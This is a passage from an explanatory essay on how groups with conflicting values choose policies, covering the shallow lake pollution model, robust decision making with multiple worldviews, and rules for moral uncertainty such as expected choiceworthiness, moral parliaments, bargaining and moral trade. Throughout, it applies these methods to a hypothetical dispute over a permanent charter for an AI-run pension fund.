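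Here *a* is the town's pollution in year *t*, and ε is the natural inflow, which varies at random. The lake loses a share *b* of its phosphorus each year as some sinks, flows out or ends up in plants. The fraction in the middle is the phosphorus that returns to the water, mainly from the sediment, and *q* sets how steeply this rises as phosphorus in the lake increases.

The irreversibility comes from that fraction. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) sets *q* to 2 and *b* to 0.42. If all inflow stopped, a lake with a phosphorus level of 0.5 would lose 0.21 in the next year and get 0.20 back, so it would slowly clear. A lake at 0.6 would lose 0.25 and get 0.26 back, so it would become dirtier even with no new pollution. Without inflow, a lake that starts below about 0.54 returns to a clean state, while one that starts above it moves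 towards a level of about 1.84 and stays there.

| Phosphorus this year | Next year, if the lake loses 42% a year | Next year, if the lake loses 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

If *b* is above 0.5, the lake recovers once the inflow stops, however dirty it is. The town therefore has to know *b* to tell whether a mistake would be temporary or permanent. With *b* at 0.42, a steady inflow of more than about 0.046 a year would eventually push a clean lake over the threshold. Natural inflow accounts for about 0.02 of that in the main version of the model, which leaves the town roughly 0.026. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a town that is unsure where the threshold lies and chooses whatever is best on average repeatedly makes the lake collapse.

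### Five groups who agree about the lake

Singh and colleagues imagined five groups of townspeople, each with one objective. The first wants the highest expected benefit over 100 years, the second the highest benefit for people today, and the third the highest benefit for future people. The fourth wants as little phosphorus as possible, and the fifth wants the best chance of staying below the threshold. All five accept the same model of the lake, so they disagree only about values.

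Even the seemingly neutral first objective contains a value judgment, because it discounts benefits by 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit in a hundred years counts for 13% as much as the same benefit today.

An ordinary analysis would give each of the five objectives a weight and combine them into one score. Many-objective planning leaves the weights out at first. A computer searches for plans that are not dominated, meaning that no other plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In this case the search found 399 such plans. The groups look at these plans and only then discuss what each would give up.

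For comparison, the researchers also found the plan that was best for the first objective alone if natural inflows were predictable. When inflows varied, this plan kept the lake below the threshold only 11% of the time. A plan that allowed for the variation did so 98% of the time, and the 399 plans did so 99–100% of the time. The 399 plans did well partly because the researchers had excluded any plan that scored below 90% on this measure.

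The remaining conflicts were mostly between present and future people, and between income and clean water. The plan that is best for people today allows as much pollution as possible in the first few years, which lowers the total benefit over the century. Plans that do well on both total benefit and benefit to future people give low priority to reducing phosphorus.

This leaves no single best plan, because each of the 399 is better than every other in at least one respect. Choosing one means deciding whose loss matters less. Singh and colleagues had no real townspeople to negotiate a choice, so they picked three plans to represent different preferences. They then tested these plans in 90,000 simulated states of the world, many with different patterns of natural inflow. The plan that was best on average under the original assumptions did much worse on all the objectives in these tests.

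The list of plans also depends on how the computer searches. Eker and Kwakkel point out that the usual method searches for candidate plans under a single reference scenario and tests only those candidates in other scenarios, so it may miss a plan that does poorly in the reference scenario but well in most others. When they searched under several scenarios, they found a wider variety of trade-offs. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three methods on the lake model and found that emphasizing robustness more during the search produced more robust plans.

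The way analysts translate a goal into mathematics can also change the result. In 2017 Julianne Quinn and colleagues published a study of four reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River, which generate electricity, water crops and protect Hanoi from floods. They called different mathematical versions of these goals "rival framings". Operating rules that minimised expected flood damage raised the risk of a catastrophic flood in exchange for more electricity. Two parties that both want "secure pensions" could have a similar problem if one means a high average pension and the other means that no pension ever falls below a minimum.

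### Three worldviews

Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, went further and let the parties disagree about the lake as well as their goals. They used three worldviews from the cultural theory of risk, which tries to explain why groups in the same society fear different things. The first three rows below follow *World Views*, a summary of the theory. The last row comes from a later description of Lempert and Turner's model.

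| | Hierarchists | Egalitarians | Individualists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature is | Tolerant within limits | Fragile | Robust |
| Main value | Stability | Equality | Growth |
| Style of management | Control | Prevention | Adaptation |
| Rule for pollution | Adjusts to conditions | Fixed | Adjusts to conditions |

In this version the town is considering a new industry. It would benefit newcomers and some of the current residents, but it would harm others and could pollute the lake. Nobody knows where the lake's threshold lies, how dirty the industry will be, or how well any policy will work. The adjustable rule is

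regulation = β × (pollution − target) + γ × warning

where the warning rises as the lake approaches its threshold. A large β makes the town react strongly to pollution above the target, and a large γ makes it react strongly to the warning. The fixed rule keeps regulation at one level whatever happens. Under either rule the town can also pay for job training, in proportion to unemployment. Each worldview has its own list of outcomes to improve or keep within limits, such as total income, peak pollution, and the gap between workers in the old and new industries.

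Lempert and Turner ran RDM, the method of testing options against many futures, separately for each worldview. Each run used that worldview's beliefs, goals and type of rule, and produced a set of non-dominated strategies. They then considered how people who held the other worldviews would see each set, and put the results in what they call a utopia–dystopia matrix. The diagonal cells are utopias, in which the world works as the people in charge expected, and the other cells are dystopias, such as when a strategy designed for a robust lake is applied to a fragile one.

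They measured regret in this matrix as a distance. If income and water quality both run from 0 to 100, one group's strategy might give another group 50 for income and 40 for water. The nearest of that group's own best strategies might give 80 for both. The regret is then

√(30² + 40²) = 50

This is convenient, but it brings back the weights that many-objective planning left out. If the analysts measured income on a scale from 0 to 200 instead, the shortfall in income would count twice as much. *Adapting water resource systems to a changing future* describes the goals of water planning as partly incommensurate, which means no common unit measures them all. A regret of 50 for egalitarians may also be much harder to bear than a regret of 50 for individualists, but the formula treats the two as equal.

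According to Lempert's talk, the matrix led to a new type of rule that egalitarians would find more acceptable. The rule keeps regulation constant until the new industry's pollution intensity falls below a set level. Lempert and Turner then looked for strategies that did well under several worldviews. They present these as a "locus for agreement", because each group can support the same strategy for its own reasons.

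The compromise therefore depended on adding an option, as it did when the pension planners added a charter with protected rights. An advantage of the method is that the matrix shows whose objection the new option has to meet. But Lempert and Turner knew what would satisfy the egalitarians because they had written the egalitarians' preferences. Real egalitarians might reject the rule because they do not trust the officials who measure the industry's pollution.

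The new rule also works partly because the egalitarians' objection depends on facts. They want strict limits because they think the lake is fragile, so cleaner industry gives them a reason to accept looser ones. A comparable rule for AI would leave decisions to people until a system's error rate fell below an agreed level. This might satisfy people who object that AI is unreliable, but not Moore, or Amodei on the question of government, who would object even if the error rate were zero.

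### Forty-nine sets of values

Three worldviews are a small set, and most people hold some mixture of them. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, replaced them with 49 "value personas". Each persona gives low, medium or high importance to four values: wealth, care for nature, change, and obedience to rules. Wealth and care for nature form a pair of opposites, as do change and obedience, and the two values in a pair can't both be high or both be low. Each pair therefore has seven possible combinations, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 personas.

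The values then determine the type of pollution rule. With low, medium and high importance written as −1, 0 and 1, the weight on the fixed rule is

μ = 0.5 − 0.25 × change + 0.25 × care for nature

A persona that dislikes change and cares a lot about nature gets μ = 1, a purely fixed rule. One that likes change and cares little about nature gets μ = 0, a purely adjustable rule. The other personas get a blend of the two rules.

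All the personas with a purely fixed rule did very badly economically, and none with a purely adjustable rule did. The fixed rules may not be the cause, because the values also determine how fragile the lake is. The critical level of pollution is 0.2 for one persona that cares strongly about nature and rules, and 0.9 for another that cares little about nature and likes change. The personas with fixed rules were therefore also the ones with fragile lakes, and Schönwandt and colleagues think the low threshold probably held back their economies.

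Real groups have behaved differently from the model in a related game. IIASA (2016), a research institute in Austria, describes players who harvested trees from a shared forest that regrew more slowly the more they cut. Teams that scored higher on egalitarianism in a questionnaire managed the forest better and earned more profit. This shows that egalitarian values need not make people poorer, but it doesn't refute the model, because the game had different rules and no new industry.

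A problem with both the personas and the worldviews is that they combine values with factual beliefs. People who love the lake may be more likely to think it fragile, but their feelings don't affect its actual threshold. Modeling the lake as each group believes it to be helps explain why the groups disagree, but to choose a policy, the town would also want to know how the lake actually behaves. For the pension fund, analysts should therefore vary people's values and the reliability of AI separately, so that the parties can see how much of their disagreement an audit might resolve.

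Schönwandt and colleagues also reran the three original worldviews with the same parameters and got significantly different results. They found only one good strategy for egalitarians, where Lempert and Turner had found a range. Total economic output ranged from 380 to 500, compared with 350 to 530 in the original. Some of the hierarchists' strategies reacted more strongly to pollution than to the warning, the opposite of the original finding. Schönwandt and colleagues used different optimisation software and did not know which random numbers the original had started from. They also stopped each search after 10,000 iterations, although their tests suggested a minimum of 20,000, and about 80,000 for every search to settle. The differences may therefore come from unfinished searches, but a town should not sign a compromise that is found with one software package and not with another.

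They did not have room to look for one strategy that would suit all 49 personas. The best strategy varied widely between personas, sometimes even between those that differed only slightly. This matters for anything meant to last, because a small change in a society's values over a century could turn a good compromise into a bad one.

### Asking people first

Lempert and Turner meant their study as a demonstration, and nobody who held any of the three worldviews took part. Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, argues that analysts should instead start by asking people what concerns them about a decision, then build models to address those concerns. Stern thinks this is more likely to make the discussion competent and legitimate. He adds that the complexity of Lempert and Turner's approach makes it harder to use and trust.

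The dispute over AI supports Stern's first point. A model that includes only stability, equality and growth has no obvious way to represent Moore's religious objection, or Amodei's view that people should sometimes stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Analysts who had begun with interviews would have heard both.

Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, is more favourable to Lempert and Turner but also asks whether their sophisticated tools could exclude people. She describes a three-year project in a small Italian town threatened by landslides. Researchers interviewed 43 people and grouped their views into three stories. Supporters of the first blamed overdevelopment of the mountain and favoured parks, trails and organic gardens. Supporters of the second blamed heavier rain and wanted at least some concrete barriers and ponds. Supporters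 of the third saw money as the main problem and thought the town should compare costs and benefits and perhaps move the few homes most at risk.

Participants chose the story closest to their own view and rewrote it together until it fitted. Each group designed a plan with technical experts, and the groups then negotiated a mixed package of measures. They did not use a utopia–dystopia matrix, though Linnerooth-Bayer thinks one could have helped in the negotiation.

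The three stories correspond loosely to the egalitarian, hierarchist and individualist worldviews, with many hybrids. This gives some support for using those categories, but the support is weakened because the researchers already knew the theory when they grouped the interviews. The case is still the best evidence here that people can agree on a plan without agreeing on values. However, all the groups wanted to avoid landslides, and a shared danger makes compromise easier.

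Linnerooth-Bayer also warns against relying on people to change their minds during such meetings. Their views often converge in the room and then revert once they are back among friends and colleagues. She therefore prefers a compromise that lets each group keep its values, though she accepts that there must be limits to how far a group's beliefs may depart from the science.

Lempert also stresses participation in his more recent work. In his 2025 paper on deep uncertainty, he calls for using several models and for experts and participants to produce solutions together. His talk includes a study with the Sacramento Area Council of Governments, which tested its transport plan against goals for mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions in 2035. But one agency already held all of these goals, so the study did not test whether rival groups could agree.

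Lempert and Turner also left out the theory's fourth worldview, fatalism. Carnegie Council's *Understanding Environmental Values* describes fatalists as seeing nature as capricious and without clear principles. Someone who thinks the same about AI, and expects powerful people to ignore any rule, has little reason to join a negotiation over a pension charter. A compromise among the other three groups could then fail because too few people are willing to defend it.

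The same source describes several Himalayan villages that gave up private ownership of their forests and managed them collectively to protect them from avalanches. When mining and tourism became the threat, the villages switched to top-down control. According to Michael Thompson, one of the developers of cultural theory, healthy governments let all four approaches flourish at once. If he is right, a good compromise may need to change the balance between the approaches over time, which an unamendable charter would prevent.

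### When no option suits everyone

For the pension fund, the simplest version of these methods would give each party its own column of regrets. The first party wants a guaranteed pension, and the second wants every generation to be free to set its own terms. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Regret of the party that wants a guarantee | Regret of the party that wants freedom |
|---|---|---|
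| Permanent charter | 0 | 80 |
| A few protected rights, with the rest renewable | 10 | 45 |
| Ordinary law | 60 | 0 |
| Ordinary law, but changes wait until after an election | 30 | 15 |

If each party can accept a regret of up to 30, only the last option is within both limits, though neither party likes it best. The parties don't have to compare their regrets with each other, because each sets its own limit.

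If the first party accepts at most 20 and the second at most 10, no proposal passes. Singh and colleagues advise such groups to lower their minimum requirements or to change the problem, for instance by adding options or objectives. This advice is reasonable for people who want an agreement, but a party content with the present arrangement can set its limit at zero, reject every proposal and keep what it has. If the permanent charter is already in force, the first party loses nothing when the talks fail.

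The parties could reduce this advantage by agreeing beforehand on a fallback, such as an ordinary law that expires after five years, in case they find no compromise. If they search thoroughly and find none, they learn that redesign alone won't end their disagreement and that they need a rule for weighing their values.

### A lake compared with an institution

A compromise is harder to find when the irreversible step is one side's goal. In the lake model, nobody in the town wants a permanently spoiled lake for its own sake, so people with any of the three worldviews have some reason to stay below the threshold. In the pension dispute, one party wants the permanence itself, and the other objects to it.

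A pension fund whose AI explains its rules to every citizen could also gradually change what citizens consider fair, whereas the lake cannot change the values of the people who judge it. If the town pollutes the lake, the egalitarians' grandchildren may still be egalitarians who think their grandparents made a terrible mistake. But if half the population objects to the fund's permanent charter at the start, and 3% of the remaining objectors come to accept it each year, only 11% of the population will still object after fifty years. An analyst who scored the charter by the values of people living then would conclude that it had become an excellent compromise, even though its terms had not changed.

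Some people who live under an institution might change their values for good reasons, and scoring every option by today's values would ignore what they had learned. The analyst could score each option by today's values, by those of people who had lived under it, and by those of people who had lived under the alternatives. A charter would fail this test if it satisfied only citizens educated under it. The test requires people who have lived under an alternative, so in a study of pension systems, for example, at least one region or country would have to keep a different system.

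## Rules for choosing between value systems

If no redesign satisfies both pension parties, somebody has to weigh their values against each other. The table shows how three options score on view A, which favours a guarantee, and view B, which favours each generation's freedom.

| Option | View A | View B | Sum | Sum if A's scores are ten times larger | Sum if B's scores are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
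| Permanent charter | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Renewable charter with protected rights | 8 | 6 | 14 | 86 | 68 |
| Human administration | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The renewable charter has the highest raw sum, but the scale from 0 to 10 is arbitrary. If we multiply A's scores by ten, they still represent the same opinions. A still ranks the permanent charter first, and the renewable one is still four-fifths of the way from the worst option to the best. But the permanent charter now has the highest sum. If we multiply B's scores instead, human administration wins. Adding up regrets has the same problem, because regrets are differences between these scores.

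The sum requires an exchange rate between A's scale and B's, which we lack. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) compares moral theories to national currencies and doubts that partly believing two theories commits anyone to a particular rate between them. In this example, the renewable charter wins if a point on A's scale is worth between half a point and three points on B's.

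Even theories that agree on a lot may not provide a rate for converting between their units of value. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to people who have had less of it. Both theories imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so one could try to set the rate by assuming that saving one person has the same value in both. But the rate then depends on the person's age. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian counts the square root of the years a person lives. For a 16-year-old the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old the gain is only 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

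### Expected choiceworthiness

Where theories are comparable, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, and credence is how confident someone is in the theory:

expected choiceworthiness = Σ (credence in a theory × the option's score on that theory)

The best argument for this rule is that it lets people hedge. In one of the book's examples, Susan must choose between three treatments and thinks there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee's welfare matters. The first treatment is fine if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong in either case. Susan is certain that the third is wrong, but it still seems the best choice, because each of the others has a 50% chance of being far worse.

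For theories without a common scale, they propose giving each equal influence by equalising the variance of their scores. They divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory's scores are from being all the same. After the division, making A's scores ten times larger no longer matters. In the pension example, the standard deviations are 4.3 for A and 4.1 for B, and the renewable charter wins if the government's credence in A is between about 34% and 76%.

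Ted Lockhart proposed giving every moral theory the same best and worst scores. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this gives too much influence to theories that class every act as either permissible or forbidden. Under Lockhart's rule, someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying might have to tell a murderer the truth.

Equal variance also has a weakness, because its result depends on which options are available. Suppose an official has 60% credence in A, and somebody proposes a fourth option, a permanent charter that also abolishes elections. It scores 0 on A and −20 on B. Nobody would choose it, but it raises B's standard deviation from 4.1 to 11.5, so the differences between B's other scores count for much less. The original permanent charter now narrowly beats the renewable one.

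MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also consider a related problem, in which somebody splits an option into two near-identical versions. They solve it by giving each option a size and dividing that size between the versions. This doesn't help with a proposal that is really new. Scaling each theory across all conceivable options would help, but nobody could do the calculation, so they tentatively accept that the result depends on the options available.

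### Following the most credible theory

An official could avoid setting exchange rates between theories by acting on whichever theory seems most credible. This rule is simple, and many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians seem to follow it. In the pension example, it leads to the permanent charter or human administration, but never to the renewable charter, because neither theory ranks that first.

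The main objection is that the choice depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the official has 60% credence in A and 40% in B, and then notices that A has two versions, one guaranteeing a pension to each person and the other to each household. If each version gets 30%, B becomes the most credible theory and the official must choose human administration, despite still being 60% confident that the permanent charter is best.

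Gustafsson once defended this rule but now rejects it for another reason. Suppose an official is evenly split between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon make it 60–40 one way or the other. The official will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a cautious option worth 4 on both. The rule always selects the bold one. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the new argument will favour it, so this plan is worth

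0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

on average, while always being cautious is worth 4. The same is true if the second theory is correct. The official therefore knows in advance that the plan is worse whichever theory is right.

Gustafsson extends this objection to equal variance. With only two options, equal variance makes the gap in value between them the same size under every theory, so the choice always follows the more credible theory. This is a problem for a government that postpones its charter to learn more, since its moral views may change along with its forecasts.

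### Moral parliaments and bargaining

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their preferred version, delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

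Suppose 30 delegates represent A and 70 represent B. Without a deal, A's delegates expect 3 points and B's expect 7. If 30 from each side agree to vote for the renewable charter, it has a 60% chance of winning the imaginary lottery and human administration has a 40% chance. A's delegates then expect 4.8 points and B's expect 7.6, so both sides gain. Once the votes are in, though, the option with the most votes wins, which here is the renewable charter. The lottery gives the majority a reason to compromise, and not actually running it avoids the risk of choosing an option that hardly anyone supports.

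The best argument for the parliament is that it finds compromises without needing an exchange rate between theories. A theory also can't gain delegates by assigning very high stakes to every question. One objection is that the result depends on which decisions the delegates consider together. Delegates who take up one question at a time cannot give way on a minor issue in return for a major one, but if they consider everything at once, nobody can work out what they would decide.

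*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) models the decision as bargaining between parts of one person, each committed to a different theory. A standard solution from John Nash is to choose the option with the largest product of gains over what each side gets without a deal. If both sides get 0 without a deal, the renewable charter scores 8 × 6 = 48 and the other two options score 0. Multiplying A's scores by ten multiplies all the products by ten, so the renewable charter still wins.

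But if human administration continues when the talks fail, B's side will refuse any deal. When people bargain with each other, their circumstances usually determine what happens without a deal. Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade* that a person bargaining between their own moral views has no such default and would have to invent one. Plant (2022) reports in *Wheeling and dealing* that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to the leading alternative. Plant explores a version that divides a person's resources between theories in proportion to their credence in each. This could work for a charity budget, but a country cannot make 60% of a charter permanent in the same way.

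### Voting

Some theories only rank options, without indicating how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it and subtracts one for every option ranked above it. They weight each theory's points by the credence assigned to that theory. The rule's main advantage is that it needs little information.

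This is also the Borda rule's main drawback in the pension example. The permanent charter gets +2 on A and −2 on B, human administration gets the reverse, and the renewable charter gets 0 on both. If the official has equal credence in both views, all three options tie, even though the renewable charter scores 8 and 6. If the official has slightly more credence in one view, the option ranked first on that view wins. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore use the rule only when a ranking is all they have.

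Votes between pairs of options can also go round in circles, a problem that Newberry and Ord acknowledge their parliament shares. Suppose three equally large groups rank the options as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent charter | Renewable charter | Human administration |
| 2 | Renewable charter | Human administration | Permanent charter |
| 3 | Human administration | Permanent charter | Renewable charter |

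Two-thirds of the parliament prefer the permanent charter to the renewable one, two-thirds prefer the renewable one to human administration, and two-thirds prefer human administration to the permanent charter. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore decide the winner. A chair who wants the permanent charter would first hold a vote between the other two options, which the renewable charter would win, and then a vote between the two charters. The losers could ordinarily call another vote, but the permanent charter would prevent this.

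### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

Most of these rules are meant for one person who is unsure what is right, and some arguments for them fail when the views belong to different people. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that only people, not theories, can be treated unfairly. Tactical voting, the usual objection to the Borda rule, is irrelevant to one person's uncertainty because theories cannot lie about their rankings, but it would be a serious problem in a real parliament. The dependence of equal variance on the available options would be another serious problem there, because A's supporters could propose abolishing elections just to reduce B's influence.

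The parliament with an imaginary lottery has the opposite problem, because its delegates must believe in a lottery that never takes place. Newberry and Ord can assume that imaginary delegates believe this, but real delegates would soon notice that no lottery is held.

A person's credence in a view also differs from the view's public support. An official who is 90% confident in A may rely on that when planning their own retirement. If only 40% of citizens hold A, that confidence does not give the official authority to bind the rest. Similarly, 60% support for B does not mean B has a 60% probability of being correct. A government choosing a charter has to consider both what is likely to be right and what people have agreed to. Most of the people a permanent charter would bind are not yet born, so the government cannot ask them.

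### A compromise that scores 3

Suppose courts turn out to be bad at protecting rights, so the renewable charter scores only 3 on each view. Its total is then 6, against 10 for each of the others. No exchange rate between the views can make it win, because more weight on A helps the permanent charter more than the renewable one, and more weight on B does the same for human administration. Newberry and Ord consider this a defect of expected choiceworthiness. They think there is a strong intuition that neither extreme is acceptable when it is barely tolerable on one of the views.

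A rule that protects the worst-off view selects the option whose lowest score on any view is highest. Here that is the compromise, whose lowest score is 3, compared with 0 for each extreme. Maximizing the Nash product, which multiplies an option's scores across the views, also selects the compromise, because its product is 9 and each extreme's is 0.

Defenders of the sum can reasonably reply that tossing a coin between the permanent charter and human administration is worth an average of 5 on each view, so both sides should prefer the toss to a compromise worth 3. Newberry and Ord's delegates, who expect a lottery, would reject the compromise for the same reason unless they disliked risk. If the options include coin tosses, the Nash rule also ranks the toss above the compromise, by 25 to 9.

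I think this reply is convincing when one person is uncertain, but less so when the choice is permanent and between different people's values. The toss is fair beforehand, but afterwards one side has to live for centuries under rules it considers barely tolerable. That side has much less reason to keep the peace than it would have under a poor compromise.

The worst-off rule needs common scales too. Adding 20 to all of A's scores doesn't change anyone's opinion, but B's score is then the lower one for every option, so the rule selects human administration. The parties could instead agree on what each side would find intolerable and measure scores from that point, though this brings back the difficulty of deciding what is good enough.

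### A view that forbids delegation

Some people may think it wrong to hand public decisions to AI, whatever the benefits. A religious objection like Governor Moore's could be of this kind. Suppose such a view forbids both charters because AI enforces them, and allows only human administration.

| Rule | Effect of the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, with infinite wrongness | Any credence above zero excludes both charters |
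| Equal variance, with the view as a ranking | Counts against both charters, but other views can outweigh it |
| Most credible theory | Decides the matter if this view has the most credence, and otherwise has no effect |
| Moral parliament | Its delegates never vote for a charter, but others can outvote them |
| Bargaining | Its side refuses any deal that includes a charter, which works as a veto if human administration is the default |
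| Protecting the worst-off view | Works as a veto if a breach counts as worse than anything on the other views |

The first row translates "at any price" literally, but the rule then can't recommend any option. An official should also have some tiny credence in a view that absolutely forbids leaving pensions to fallible humans, so every option has a chance of being infinitely wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord refuse to avoid this problem by giving such views zero credence, because that would mean being certain that no evidence could ever support them. Their main reply is that infinite values cause the same problem in ordinary decisions under uncertainty, such as when there is a small chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven.

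They also suggest treating an absolutist view as a ranking, since it may not specify how much worse a forbidden act is. If A and B split the remaining credence equally and the original scores apply, the prohibition then needs about 17% credence for human administration to win. This gives sensible results, but it allows the other views to outweigh a prohibition that was meant to be absolute.

A veto represents the view more faithfully. It is easier to justify when it protects a person's own affairs, so the fund could let objectors have a human official decide their claims. That would satisfy people who refuse to let AI decide their own claims, but not those who think nobody may delegate such decisions to AI.

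### Moral trade

People with different values can sometimes do better by trading than by looking for one option to share. Ord calls this moral trade. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the world is better for it. They don't need to measure their values on a common scale, because each only has to judge whether the deal is better than no deal.

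The pension parties disagree directly about permanence, but they can still trade if they also care about something else. In another of Ord's examples, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a campaign over gun control. They would do better to give the $2,000 to a charity they both support. Similarly, the party that wants a guarantee might accept a renewable charter if the other party agreed to higher minimum pensions.

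Such deals require each party to trust that the other will keep its promise and would have acted differently without the deal. A party could pretend to want a permanent charter so that its opponents would offer it concessions to settle for less.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider trade the most likely route to a very good future if such futures are rare and hard to reach. For example, if most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a minority wants as much well-being as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might also build a society that has both.

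Trade achieves much less when two groups want as much as possible of the same resources for incompatible purposes. Similar values can make trade harder. For example, two groups that both value worship but worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than from trading with environmentalists.

Forethought also lists ways in which trade can fail:

- If only a few people hold power, the best values may have nobody to bargain for them.
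- A majority might ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.
- One group might threaten to do something that another considers terrible in order to extract concessions. Even if groups rarely carry out such threats, the harm could cancel much of the gain from trade.

The timing of the bargaining also matters, because people who are poor today might settle for a comfortable life now but may want galaxies if they are already very rich when the bargaining starts.

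Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help by making contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts also carry a risk of lock-in, because they are much like unamendable charters. People who were not party to them, including later generations, may have good reasons to object. Expiry dates would help, but they would have the same drawbacks as other sunset clauses.

### Choices that change the values used to judge them

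All these rules start from a set of values, and a long-lasting institution can change those values. Suppose the population is evenly split between A and B today. After a century of the permanent charter, 90% hold A. After a century of human administration, 80% hold B. Under the renewable charter the split stays even. With the original scores, and assuming for simplicity that they are comparable, the average scores are:

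| Option | Judged by today's population | Judged by the people who have lived under it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent charter | 5 | 9 |
| Renewable charter | 7 | 7 |
| Human administration | 5 | 8 |

A government that tried to please later generations would choose the permanent charter, because it is the best at producing people who like it.

The more strongly the charter shapes opinion, the weaker later approval is as evidence that the charter is good. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the charter is good, and that people would approve of a good charter 95% of the time. If people form their opinions independently, they might approve of a bad charter 20% of the time, so their approval would raise the observer's confidence to 83%. If the fund's AI has shaped their opinions, they might approve of a bad charter 90% of the time, so their approval would raise it only to 51%. Rejection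 would be more informative in that case, lowering the observer's confidence from 50% to 33%.

The same caution applies to our own values. Forethought points out that we are bound to think modern values better than older ones, because the history that produced modern values also produced ours. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. The change may well have been an improvement, but their disapproval is poor evidence of that. Digital minds could be an extreme case, since their makers might design them never to complain about servitude.

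One way to test whether people have learned something is to ask if the arguments that changed their minds would also have persuaded those who lived before the change. But a good argument can fail this test. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Another test is whether later citizens know the strongest objections raised before the charter took effect and can explain what is wrong with them. This would require someone other than the fund to preserve the objections in their original form and teach them.
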